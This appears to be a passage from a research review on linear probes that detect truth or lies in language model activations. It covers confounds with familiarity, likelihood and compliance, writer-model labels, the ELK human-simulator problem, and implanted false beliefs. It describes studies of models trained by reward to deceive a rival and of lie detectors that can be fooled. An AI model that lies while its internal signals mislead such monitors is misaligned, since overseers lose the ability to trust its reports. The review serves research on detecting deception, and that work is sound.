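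The paper used average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each altered dataset was. It checked this measure on the OLMo models, whose training data is public. Datasets whose six-token sequences appeared more often in the training data generally had lower perplexity (correlation −0.69).

Haller and colleagues tested the separation of true and false statements with three methods. Two were classifiers trained on activations, one linear and one a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. The third, P(True), uses the model's answer when prompted to judge whether a statement is correct. With Llama-3.1-8B and Azaria and Mitchell's statements, all three started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose.

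Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a line fitted to AUROC and perplexity. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two classifiers and −0.64 for P(True). On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, the neural network's slope was −1.76. The slopes can be roughly compared with each other, but readers can't tell from them how much AUROC was lost. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but some are as low as −5.30, though an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1.

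The classifiers were both trained and tested on the altered text, so probes failing on a new kind of input does not fully explain the decline. But some alterations may have removed information the model needed, since five typos in a short sentence can make a city's name unrecognisable. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the original text and used the same layer for the altered versions, which may have put the altered versions at a disadvantage.

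Familiarity doesn't explain all of the results. Translation lowered the AUROC considerably while barely changing perplexity. Negation harmed P(True) but neither of the activation classifiers. The slope for Gemma-3-4B was almost flat, while the largest Llama model had the steepest decline. The study shows that the separation depends on a statement's form in most of these models, but not that a probe measures familiarity instead of truth.

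In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of that kind of confusion. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then divided the wrong answers by whether the model had relied on what it associates with the subject. To measure this, they blocked attention to the subject's name, so the model could not use it to choose an answer, and recorded how much the predictions changed.

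If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the error counted as "associated". "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace is an example, because the two names often appear together. Otherwise the error was "unassociated", as when a model guesses "Portland" for a person it knows nothing about. (Cheang and colleagues' example of a correct use of the Chicago association is that Obama studied there. In fact, Obama taught there and studied elsewhere, so people can make this kind of mistake too.)

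Existing detectors separated LLaMA's unassociated errors from its correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. The gap is partly due to how they define associated errors, which are those that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. It still matters, because about 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated, so a detector could score well overall while missing most of the associated ones.

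When researchers make false statements by swapping in random values, most of the statements pair things that have no association, so a probe can reject them without using truth. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a harder test because Sydney and Australia are closely associated. A writer model can produce many such statements if asked for common mix-ups.

Statements that are neither true nor false can also help test whether a probe follows familiarity. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses statements about fictional things, which a model may have read about, and about invented things, which it can't have read about. There is no obvious reason for a truth probe to score one kind higher than the other, so a consistent gap would suggest that it responds to familiarity. The fictional statements should include some that are false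 within their story, because otherwise the probe might be responding to what is true in the story.

### Setting truth against an instruction

In ordinary training data, a true answer is usually also the probable answer and the one the user asked for. Von Klinski and colleagues built tests that separate these properties and ran them on nine earlier probes and one of their own. (They count eight earlier probes, but their table lists nine, one of which is their adaptation of another.) All ten are linear and differ mainly in their training data.

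The first tests used the persona questions. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They sampled five answers from the assistant to each question and dropped any question where its answer disagreed with the facts. A flat-earther persona's claim that the Earth is flat therefore counts as a lie, even though it fits the role.

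In one version, each answer follows the system prompt that produced it, either the persona prompt or the assistant prompt, so a probe can do well just by telling the two prompts apart. In the "shared persona" version, both answers follow the persona prompt. This removes the shortcut, and it also makes the true answer less probable and less obedient than the false one.

Three smaller tests each set truth against one property:

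- **Likelihood.** The prompt describes a game that gives points for false answers, and in almost all of its 16 completed rounds the answer was false. In round 17, the model is asked whether 11 is prime, and the researchers prefill either "Yes" or "No". The false answer was more probable in every pair.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says the reply may agree or disagree with Nora, so neither 42 nor 13 breaks an instruction.
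- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The researchers prefill "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Other items require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket does not give away the label.

The table shows the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
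|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest or untruthful instructions (Zou and colleagues) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| A similar design (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
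| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: statements, plus answers that break an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

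Most of the earlier probes did well when each answer followed its own prompt, but some of them scored far lower in the shared-persona test. The probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Prefilling an answer that the model would not have given can't fully explain the drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues instead put both answers after the assistant prompt.

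Compliance caused the most trouble. Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they usually ranked the wrong sum in the right brackets above the right sum in the wrong brackets. The ninth scored 0.956, but this is weak evidence that it follows truth, because it scored close to 0 on persona belief and well below chance on the answers with their own prompts.

The plain-text probe's score of 0.070 is the most surprising, because its training data contained no instructions and so compliance was not a confound in the usual sense. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that chat models are trained to be honest as one of many rules, so their activations represent dishonesty partly as rule-breaking. Another possibility is that the activations after an answer carry a general signal that something is wrong with it, which the wrong brackets trigger more strongly than the wrong sum.

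A probe could pass the likelihood test without any information about prime numbers, because each round includes a line giving the correct answer, such as "Factual assessment: Yes." The probe would only need to detect whether the answer matches that line.

### A probe trained on answers that break the rules

The new probe uses plain facts, negated facts and a third kind of example that separates truth from obedience. In the third kind, the system prompt instructs the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers prefill both answers and label "Yes" as honest. The two answers together have over 99% of the probability, and the instruction makes the false one far more probable.

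Some of the improvement came from reading the activation at the token that ends the reply instead of at the statement's last token. This raised the plain-text probe's score on the answers with their own prompts from 0.628 to 0.900. But its compliance score was still only 0.164, and putting the statements into chat format didn't help. Adding the instruction-breaking answers raised the compliance score to 1.000.

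The perfect scores on the three small tests are weak evidence that the new probe detects truth in general, because these tests closely resemble its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues say the scores are unsurprising. The score of 0.976 in the shared-persona test is better evidence, since those answers are full sentences on many subjects and the instruction gives the model a role to play. The probe also scored 0.980 when every answer suited its own prompt, so it has not simply learned to rate disobedient answers higher.

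Results on other models were less consistent. In the shared-persona test on Gemma 3 27B, the new probe scored 0.900, slightly below the 0.934 scored by the earlier probe, which was trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt. On compliance, the earlier probe scored 0.989 with Gemma and 0.032 with Llama. Results from one reader model are therefore weak evidence of how well the same training data will work on another.

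A probe can pass all three small tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on each test but only 0.171 with shared personas. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounds they have not identified.

Fictional roles were the hardest for the new probe. On Llama, its lowest shared-persona scores were 0.892 for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books and 0.894 for a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation. Models' training data includes a lot of text about these worlds, and von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world.

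*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to models playing people from earlier eras, and acknowledges that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. But a second probe, trained to separate claims that people of an era believed from other false claims, had a direction almost unrelated to the truth probe's. At least in that study, the signal for a persona's beliefs differed from the signal for truth.

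Context can also change the direction that represents truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh and colleagues had models write completions supporting or rejecting a claim, with and without a relevant passage. For each claim, they subtracted the false completion's activations from the true one's, both with and without the passage, and measured the angle between the two differences. The differences were almost at right angles in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle ones. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted the model's prior knowledge than when it agreed. They kept only claims where the model followed the instruction every time, so disobedience can't explain this result. Even a probe that correctly identifies truth in isolated statements may therefore be less accurate after a prompt full of false claims.

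### Why a validation score cannot settle the question

All of these cases share a logical problem. If every true statement in a dataset is probable and every false one is improbable, the labels "true" and "probable" are identical. A probe trained on one set of labels is then the same as a probe trained on the other, so its score on held-out items where the labels still agree cannot show which property it has learned.

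Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With either listener, the true bit therefore completely determines the answer the game requires.

A probe trained only on ally trials can therefore be read as a detector of either the true bit or the required answer. If its AUROC for the true bit on rival trials is a, its AUROC for the required answer is exactly 1 − a, because the two sets of labels are opposites. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and so 0.994 for the required answer. Probes trained on both ally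 and rival trials recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu also found two probes of Llama-3.1-8B that did equally well in validation but performed very differently on other trials. Both were trained on ally trials, but under different system prompts. Under one of these prompts, both classified every held-back ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

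The game is much simpler than real deception. The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may just be detecting a copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of trial could still recover it, but only from deeper layers. None of the models tested on this version deceived reliably. The probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

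As in the earlier example with sentence length, a probe can learn a mixture of two aliased properties. Suppose the first number in a two-number activation vector records truth and the second records likelihood on a larger scale. Probable truths are at (1, 3) and improbable falsehoods are at (0, 0), so a difference-of-means probe has the direction (1, 3). It gives an improbable truth at (1, 0) a score of 1 and a probable falsehood at (0, 3) a score of 9.

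Adding examples that break the link helps, but how many are needed depends on the type of probe. If a share s of each class consists of improbable truths or probable falsehoods, the difference of means becomes:

w = (1, 3(1 − 2s))

When s is 10%, w is (1, 2.4), and the probable falsehood still scores far higher than the improbable truth. The likelihood part disappears only when s reaches 50%. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights needs far fewer of these examples, because it tends towards the direction that best separates the four points, which is (1, 0) whatever their proportions. Real activations are noisier, so a handful might not be enough. Instruction-breaking answers made up a third of von Klinski and colleagues' training data.

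A researcher can ask the writer model for surprising truths and popular misconceptions, then compute their likelihoods under the reader model to check that truth and likelihood are no longer linked. The test set needs such statements too, or the score will not show whether adding them to the training set helped. Separating truth from the writer model's own opinion is harder, because the writer model can't pick out the statements it is wrong about.

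## Whether one model's knowledge can label data for reading another's

A writer model can't point out its own mistakes, and this leads to an objection to the whole method. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The labels record what the writer model treats as true.
2. A probe learns whatever its labels record.
3. Therefore the probe detects agreement with the writer model, and not truth or what the reader model treats as true.

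Both premises are partly true, but it is too strong to conclude that a probe trained on Llama's activations with Claude's statements reveals only what Claude would accept. The usual tests can't refute that conclusion, however.

### Three answers for every statement

A statement's truth (T) can differ from whether the writer model treats it as true (W), and both can differ from whether the reader model does (R). A model treats a statement as true if it consistently accepts the statement when asked in a neutral way.

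Each of the three is either "true" or "false", so they can't all differ. Either they all agree or exactly one stands apart. The W and R columns here are made up for illustration:

| Statement | T | W | R | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True | True | All agree |
| Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet | False | True | False | The reader knows better than the writer |
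| Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal | False | False | True | The reader's knowledge is out of date |
| Camels store water in their humps | False | True | True | Both models share a misconception |

Any two of the three kinds of disagreement are enough to identify what a probe matches. For example, a probe that classifies the Pluto statement as false and the PayPal statement as true matches only R.

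A researcher who wants to catch a chatbot's factual mistakes needs T, but one who wants to catch its lies needs R, because a model that repeats an outdated fact it treats as true is not lying. Labeling the PayPal statement "false" would therefore be a mistake when training a lie detector, even though the statement is false.

The scheme doesn't cover the common case in which a fact never appeared in the reader model's training data. The model may then have learned nothing about whether the fact is true, in which case its answer is a guess. Even an accurate label can't help the probe then, because the probe can only fit noise or cues in the wording.

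### Testing the two premises

The first premise fits best when labels are taken from the request and left unchecked, but even then it isn't exact. A writer model W, asked for a falsehood, might write "Some birds cannot fly". W would probably accept that sentence if asked about it later, so the label "false" doesn't match W's own view. Checking weakens the premise further, because a label that a person has corrected using a reliable source no longer depends on W.

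The second premise leaves out the reader model. A probe's only input is the reader's activations, so it can learn to predict W only if those activations distinguish the statements the writer accepts from those it rejects.

Suppose the writer model mislabels 20 of 1,000 training statements, ten in each class of 500. If the reader model's activations don't distinguish those 20 from the rest, they act as random errors, which shorten the difference-of-means vector by 4% without changing its direction. If the reader's activations also encode the facts, the probe will classify most of the 20 correctly despite their training labels. But if the 20 errors reflect popular misconceptions, and the reader's activations mark claims that people often repeat, the probe can learn to reproduce the writer's labels.

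Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, a sum counts as correct under the Bob rule if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 34 = 56 is correct and 12 + 34 = 46 is not. They produced 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

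Mallen and colleagues trained some of their probes on Bob's wrong answers. When they applied these probes to Alice prompts, the probes did not switch to the correct answers the model was now giving. This supports the second premise, since a probe trained on systematically wrong labels learned a wrong rule and kept to it. However, the reader in this experiment had been trained on that rule, so its activations could be expected to represent it, whereas a reader model has not been trained on the mistakes of an unrelated writer.

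### From easy statements to hard ones

A common reply to the objection is that simple facts aren't specific to any one model. Claude, Llama and an atlas all give "Paris is in France" the same label, so it makes little difference that Claude wrote the sentence. This is a good defence of the labels, but it doesn't settle what the probe learns from them. If T, W and R agree on every training statement, a probe could track any of them. The reply works only if the probe still tracks the right one on harder statements.

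Mallen and colleagues also tested this, training probes on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and evaluating them on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions, where the model's output was unreliable. Like Garg, they scored each probe by the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that it recovered.

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice prompts, which averaged 0.87. The best method was a logistic regression that used the activations for both possible answers to each question. It reached 0.79, and Mallen and colleagues reported that it closed 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

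In middle layers, the probes' predictions usually matched the correct answers, but in later layers they sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of question used for training, judged by how far AUROC was above 0.5. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the chosen layer needs at least 0.88. This rule doesn't require any labels for the Bob questions.

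These results are encouraging. They show that a probe can extend beyond its training questions, but because the easy labels were correct, they don't show that it can withstand a writer's mistakes. The fine-tuning was also light, using only a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights, the best method's share of the gap fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

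Mallen and colleagues adapted their measure from a study of weak supervision by Burns and colleagues, who tested whether fine-tuning a stronger model on flawed labels can still bring out what it knows. The result probably depends on how similar the labeling model's mistakes are to the stronger model's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warns that this could reduce the benefit of training one model with another.

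Avoiding labels altogether is difficult. One unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about one. It recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on easy Alice questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions. It also needs some labels to determine which end of the direction means "true".

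### Mistakes that models share

Shared misconceptions are the hardest case, because even a perfect reading of R would agree with the wrong label. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company.

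These figures don't measure how often two models get the same question wrong. If both choose the same wrong option, both would probably accept the false statement built from it, and that is the case where T differs from both models' judgments.

Models also share errors in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

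Models may sometimes appear to share errors because the answer key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates, where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59. An audit flagged possible answer-key mistakes in 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. Most of the shared error therefore had another source, such as similar training text or something about the questions.

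### Why a test labelled by the writer can't decide

Suppose the writer model also labels the test set of 1,000 statements, and W differs from T on 1% of them. A perfect probe for W scores 100%. A perfect probe for T scores 99%, because its answers are marked wrong on the ten statements the writer mislabeled. A researcher who wants a probe for T but chooses the higher score will therefore choose the probe for W.

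In practice, the difference would be hard to detect. If each probe also makes random mistakes on 5% of statements, the probe for W scores 95.0% on average and the probe for T scores 94.1%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the probe for T could easily score higher than the probe for W.

Kim and colleagues found the same distortion when one model grades others. They treated one model's answers as correct and scored the other models against them. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because shared mistakes counted as correct answers. It underrated more accurate models, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the judge's own answer was wrong. Some judges also considerably overrated models from their own company.

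A researcher can get around this by checking only the statements where the probe disagrees with the writer, rather than all 1,000 labels. In the example with 5% random mistakes, the probe for T disagrees on about 59 statements, and the label is wrong on nine or ten of those. The probe for W disagrees on about 50, and almost never because the label is wrong. Fewer than 60 careful checks can therefore separate two probes whose scores look the same. This method can't reveal shared misconceptions, because the writer and the probe both get those statements wrong.

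### Human labels have the same problem

If people replace the writer model, the labels contain their mistakes instead of the model's, but the objection still applies. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the general problem before anyone trained probes on ChatGPT's sentences.

In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Someone could fool the camera, and the predictor's internal state would then reflect the tampering even though the picture looked normal. The designers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses that internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on simple situations where people are sure of the answer.

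Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One, the "direct translator", converts the predictor's knowledge into answers that people can understand. The other, the "human simulator", answers with what a person would conclude from the camera picture. If the labels are perfect, both give the same answers in training, so training can't separate them. If people make even one labelling mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake. But it gives the wrong answer whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

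If a writer model W labels the data instead of a person, the human simulator becomes a probe that predicts W's judgments. People who look facts up can label more accurately than a model working from memory, because their labels depend on the source, but they can still repeat the source's errors.

The comparison is limited because Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter powerful enough to carry out a person's reasoning, whereas a linear probe only adds up weighted numbers. The probe can imitate a labeller only if the reader model already represents what the labeller would say. It plausibly does, since language models learn to predict what people will write. The study of historical role-play found one direction for truth and an almost unrelated one for what people of an era believed. If a reader model contains both directions, a probe could find either.

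Extra training rules don't easily exclude the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding a reporter for answers that are hard to predict or that change with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could satisfy this rule by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit what a person can see. Its answers would then vary without becoming more honest.

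### Implanting false facts in the reader

The most direct way to separate T from R is to change R. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) trained a reader, Llama 3.3 70B, to accept false claims, usually one at a time. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They then fine-tuned the reader on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

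The 24 facts ranged from the absurd to the plausible. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. A subtler one was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Others were false accounts of recent events, some from before the model's training data ended and some from after.

Slocum and colleagues then applied truth probes trained on statements from DBpedia14, none of which were written by a language model. This dataset sorts descriptions of real things into 14 categories, such as company, artist and plant. Each of the 200 training items contained a description and two categories, followed by the right choice or the wrong one. For example, an item might describe a Colombian airline and classify it as a company or as a plant.

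For each implanted fact, 40 two-option questions were turned into pairs of statements, one true and one matching the false fact. The belief counted as implanted in a pair only if the probe labeled the true statement false and the false statement true. The probe did this at a high rate for most kinds of fact, but not for the most absurd ones.

This counts against the objection. Whoever compiled the labels for airlines and plants would presumably label the claim about Roman concrete false, so a probe that detected agreement with the labeller should have classified it as false too. Instead, the probe's output varied with the reader.

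But it doesn't establish that the probe follows R. After 40,000 documents about self-repairing concrete, a statement of that claim is also more probable and familiar to the reader, so a probe that followed likelihood could give the same result.

The results for prompted models strengthen this doubt. When Slocum and colleagues used a persuasive system prompt instead of fine-tuning, the probes again classified most of the false claims as true. Yet the prompted models often abandoned the claims when challenged, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept to them. But when a system prompt told the models to examine their beliefs critically, the probes' truth scores for the claims fell more in the prompted models than in the fine-tuned ones.

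### Probes trained to find the implants

Slocum and colleagues also asked whether any linear direction could separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained "adversarial" probes on questions about 59 of the 60 facts, labelled by actual truth, and tested them on the one left out. They included the true implants so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

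These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all five about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before that cutoff. In a version without the true implants, the probes detected more of the falsehoods about recent events before the cutoff.

Slocum and colleagues point out that the model may not have disbelieved the facts that the probes picked out, since a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. They broke down one such probe using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. Some of the main features concerned falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and wrong claims about geography. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to words suggesting that something is normal or conventional.

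The last kind probably comes from the writer model's style. The synthetic documents contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text did. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the probe used this difference to separate the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. The true implants may not fully control for this difference, because a writer has less reason to call a true fact surprising. Slocum and colleagues recommend keeping the writer model from describing the implanted facts as unexpected.

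The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in any generated dataset. Whenever a label disagrees with what the reader treats as true, fitting pushes the probe toward some other feature that predicts the label, and the writer's habits are an obvious candidate.

### Finding out what the reader treats as true

A researcher who wants a probe for R could avoid the writer's opinions by labelling each statement with the reader's own view. The usual method is to ask the reader about each statement several times in neutral wording and keep only the statements that get consistent answers. The persona questions used to stress-test lie detectors were filtered in a similar way.

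Agreement across versions of a question is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader that guesses yes or no at random gives the same answer to five versions 1 time in 16, and to ten versions 1 time in 512. But models don't guess at random, and one with a habit of answering "yes" could pass any number of repetitions. Asking about the negated statement as well would expose that habit, but not a plausible association that the reader has picked up and applies every time. One could argue, though, that such a reader does hold a view.

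Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept that consistent answers are often enough to establish what a model believes in a particular context. They worry more about whether the belief stays the same when the context changes. A lie detector needs examples where a model believes one thing and says another. Researchers often measure the belief under one prompt and the statement under another, but the statement isn't a lie if the second prompt changed the belief.

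Smith and colleagues found signs that a system prompt can change what a model believes about itself. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Neither did prompts from a set of fictional scenarios for testing honesty, where a message saying that the role-play was over almost always restored Gemini's usual identity. Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was just following the first prompt closely, but rejected that explanation because the "pretend" version behaved differently. They concluded that the first prompt had changed Gemini's belief about which model it was.

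The word "belief" poses a deeper difficulty. Smith and colleagues define it practically: a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps us predict the system's behavior. We can often infer a person's beliefs from their actions because we have a good idea of what they want, but it is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. In a plain conversation, a model's only action is producing text, so if it contradicts itself, we have no other behavior to show which statement it believes. Under this definition, some questions about R may have no exact answer.

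Researchers who implant a belief in a model still have to check whether the implant worked, as Smith and colleagues also note. They have to use the same questions and probes as for any other belief.

Different measures of belief can also disagree. For *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote false statements that a historical figure would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an "aether". On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the probes' score for these claims by 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. A more intensive method of character training raised the score by 0.12, but the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. Challenging the model would therefore suggest a much larger change in its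 beliefs than probing it would.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in simple arithmetic too, probes can often recover the correct result from a model's activations when its output is wrong. The model may represent the right answer but fail to output it. Alternatively, the probe may have learned to do the arithmetic itself from the numbers in the question, in which case the probe's output is not evidence of R. The paper tests the second explanation by comparing how well probes predict the answer and these numbers, but it does not claim that the probes read a clean representation of the correct answer.

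One recent check needs no labelled statements, so the objection about labels from a writer model doesn't apply to it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a "Jacobian lens", which translates a model's middle-layer activations into the words they point towards, and measures how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appear. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false fact in the prompt raised this measure well above its usual level, but the measure stayed low in a model fine-tuned on documents about that fact. The check still depends on the choice of words, and a model could treat a claim as false without activating any of them.

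That project also shows that a measure can become weaker evidence of belief when training rewards the behaviour it measures. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for acting on a false fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. The model's belief scores rose, but they measured much the same behaviour that the training had rewarded.

### When the writer and the reader are the same model

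If one model both writes and reads the statements, W and R should nearly always match, which leaves two cases, one where both match the truth and one where the model is wrong. This circularity is harmless for finding out what the model treats as true, because the labels record exactly that, but it is much more serious for catching the model's factual mistakes, because every misconception is labeled wrongly in both training and testing.

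Using a close relative of the reader as the writer would probably differ little from using the reader itself. Kim and colleagues found that a text-only Llama model and a vision model based on it gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Company names aren't a reliable way to tell which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

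Having an unrelated model write the statements is somewhat better, but different models' errors are still correlated. In the study of numerical estimates, the correlation between errors was 0.59 for answers from different models, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model.

Even with a single model, W and R can differ, because a model can write a sentence it does not accept. It may choose a word that leaves it no accurate way to finish the sentence, as GPT-4 did with Pluto. Asking the model in a new conversation whether each sentence is true would catch some of these slips, but not misconceptions, because the model would give the same wrong answer.

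Azaria and Mitchell tested probes on sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated by taking the most probable next word at every step. The probes could still partly rank these sentences by truth, so the model's activations contained some information about which of them were wrong. Finding this out required labels from outside the model.

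## How well probes trained on generated statements work on other text

A probe that has learned to detect truth should work on text unlike its training data. Many studies train probes on one kind of statement and test them on another, but few isolate the effect of having a model write the statements, because the two sets usually also differ in subject and difficulty.

### From tables to ChatGPT's facts

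When Azaria and Mitchell held back the scientific facts, the probe had seen only sentences built from tables and faced only sentences written by ChatGPT. These are the accuracies at the layer with the best average for each reader model:

| Held-out topic | Source of statements | OPT-6.7b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Tables | 81% | 92% |
| Companies | Tables | 81% | 87% |
| Inventions | Tables | 73% | 89% |
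| Scientific facts | ChatGPT | 68% | 83% |
| Chemical elements | Tables | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | Tables | 61% | 78% |

With OPT as the reader model, probes trained on templates were 13 points less accurate on ChatGPT's scientific facts than on cities. ChatGPT's prose may not explain the gap, since the probes did even worse on elements and animals, which came from tables like the training data. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the scores depend on what the reader model learned in training, since OPT's training text probably covered cities and companies better than elements. Replacing OPT with Llama raised accuracy on the scientific facts by 14 points, so the choice of reader model mattered about as much as the topic here.

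Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 probes per layer and got similar results, including 81% on the scientific facts with Llama.

Azaria and Mitchell didn't train a probe on ChatGPT's facts alone and test it on the other topics. When they tested on one of those topics, ChatGPT's sentences made up only about an eighth of the training data, so the scores are mostly evidence about probes trained on table-made statements.

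A probe that works on an unfamiliar topic can still fail when a familiar sentence changes slightly. Marks and Tegmark cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing "not".

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on sentences they made from templates, then tested them on other templates and on less uniform collections, including CommonClaim. The probes sometimes transferred very well between templates. With the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction along which activations for city sentences varied most also separated true from false statements in some of the less uniform collections.

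CommonClaim is a messier test. One sentence labeled true is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which a cook could dispute. One labeled false is "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous", which makes a claim about popular belief as well as about platypuses. If a probe does worse on these sentences than on templates, GPT-3's style may explain little of the drop. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on each test set to estimate how much of a low score comes from the test set itself. They didn't otherwise train on CommonClaim, so their results don't show how well a probe trained on GPT-3's sentences works on templates.

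### Why the cut-off had to move

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on the full true-false dataset and tested them on 245 sentences written by OPT. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy from 64% to 71%.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the probe's errors. About 119 of the 245 sentences were true. If the probe called 70% of the sentences true and was right on 64%, it must have accepted most of the true ones (about 101 of 119) but also more than half of the false ones (about 71 of 126).

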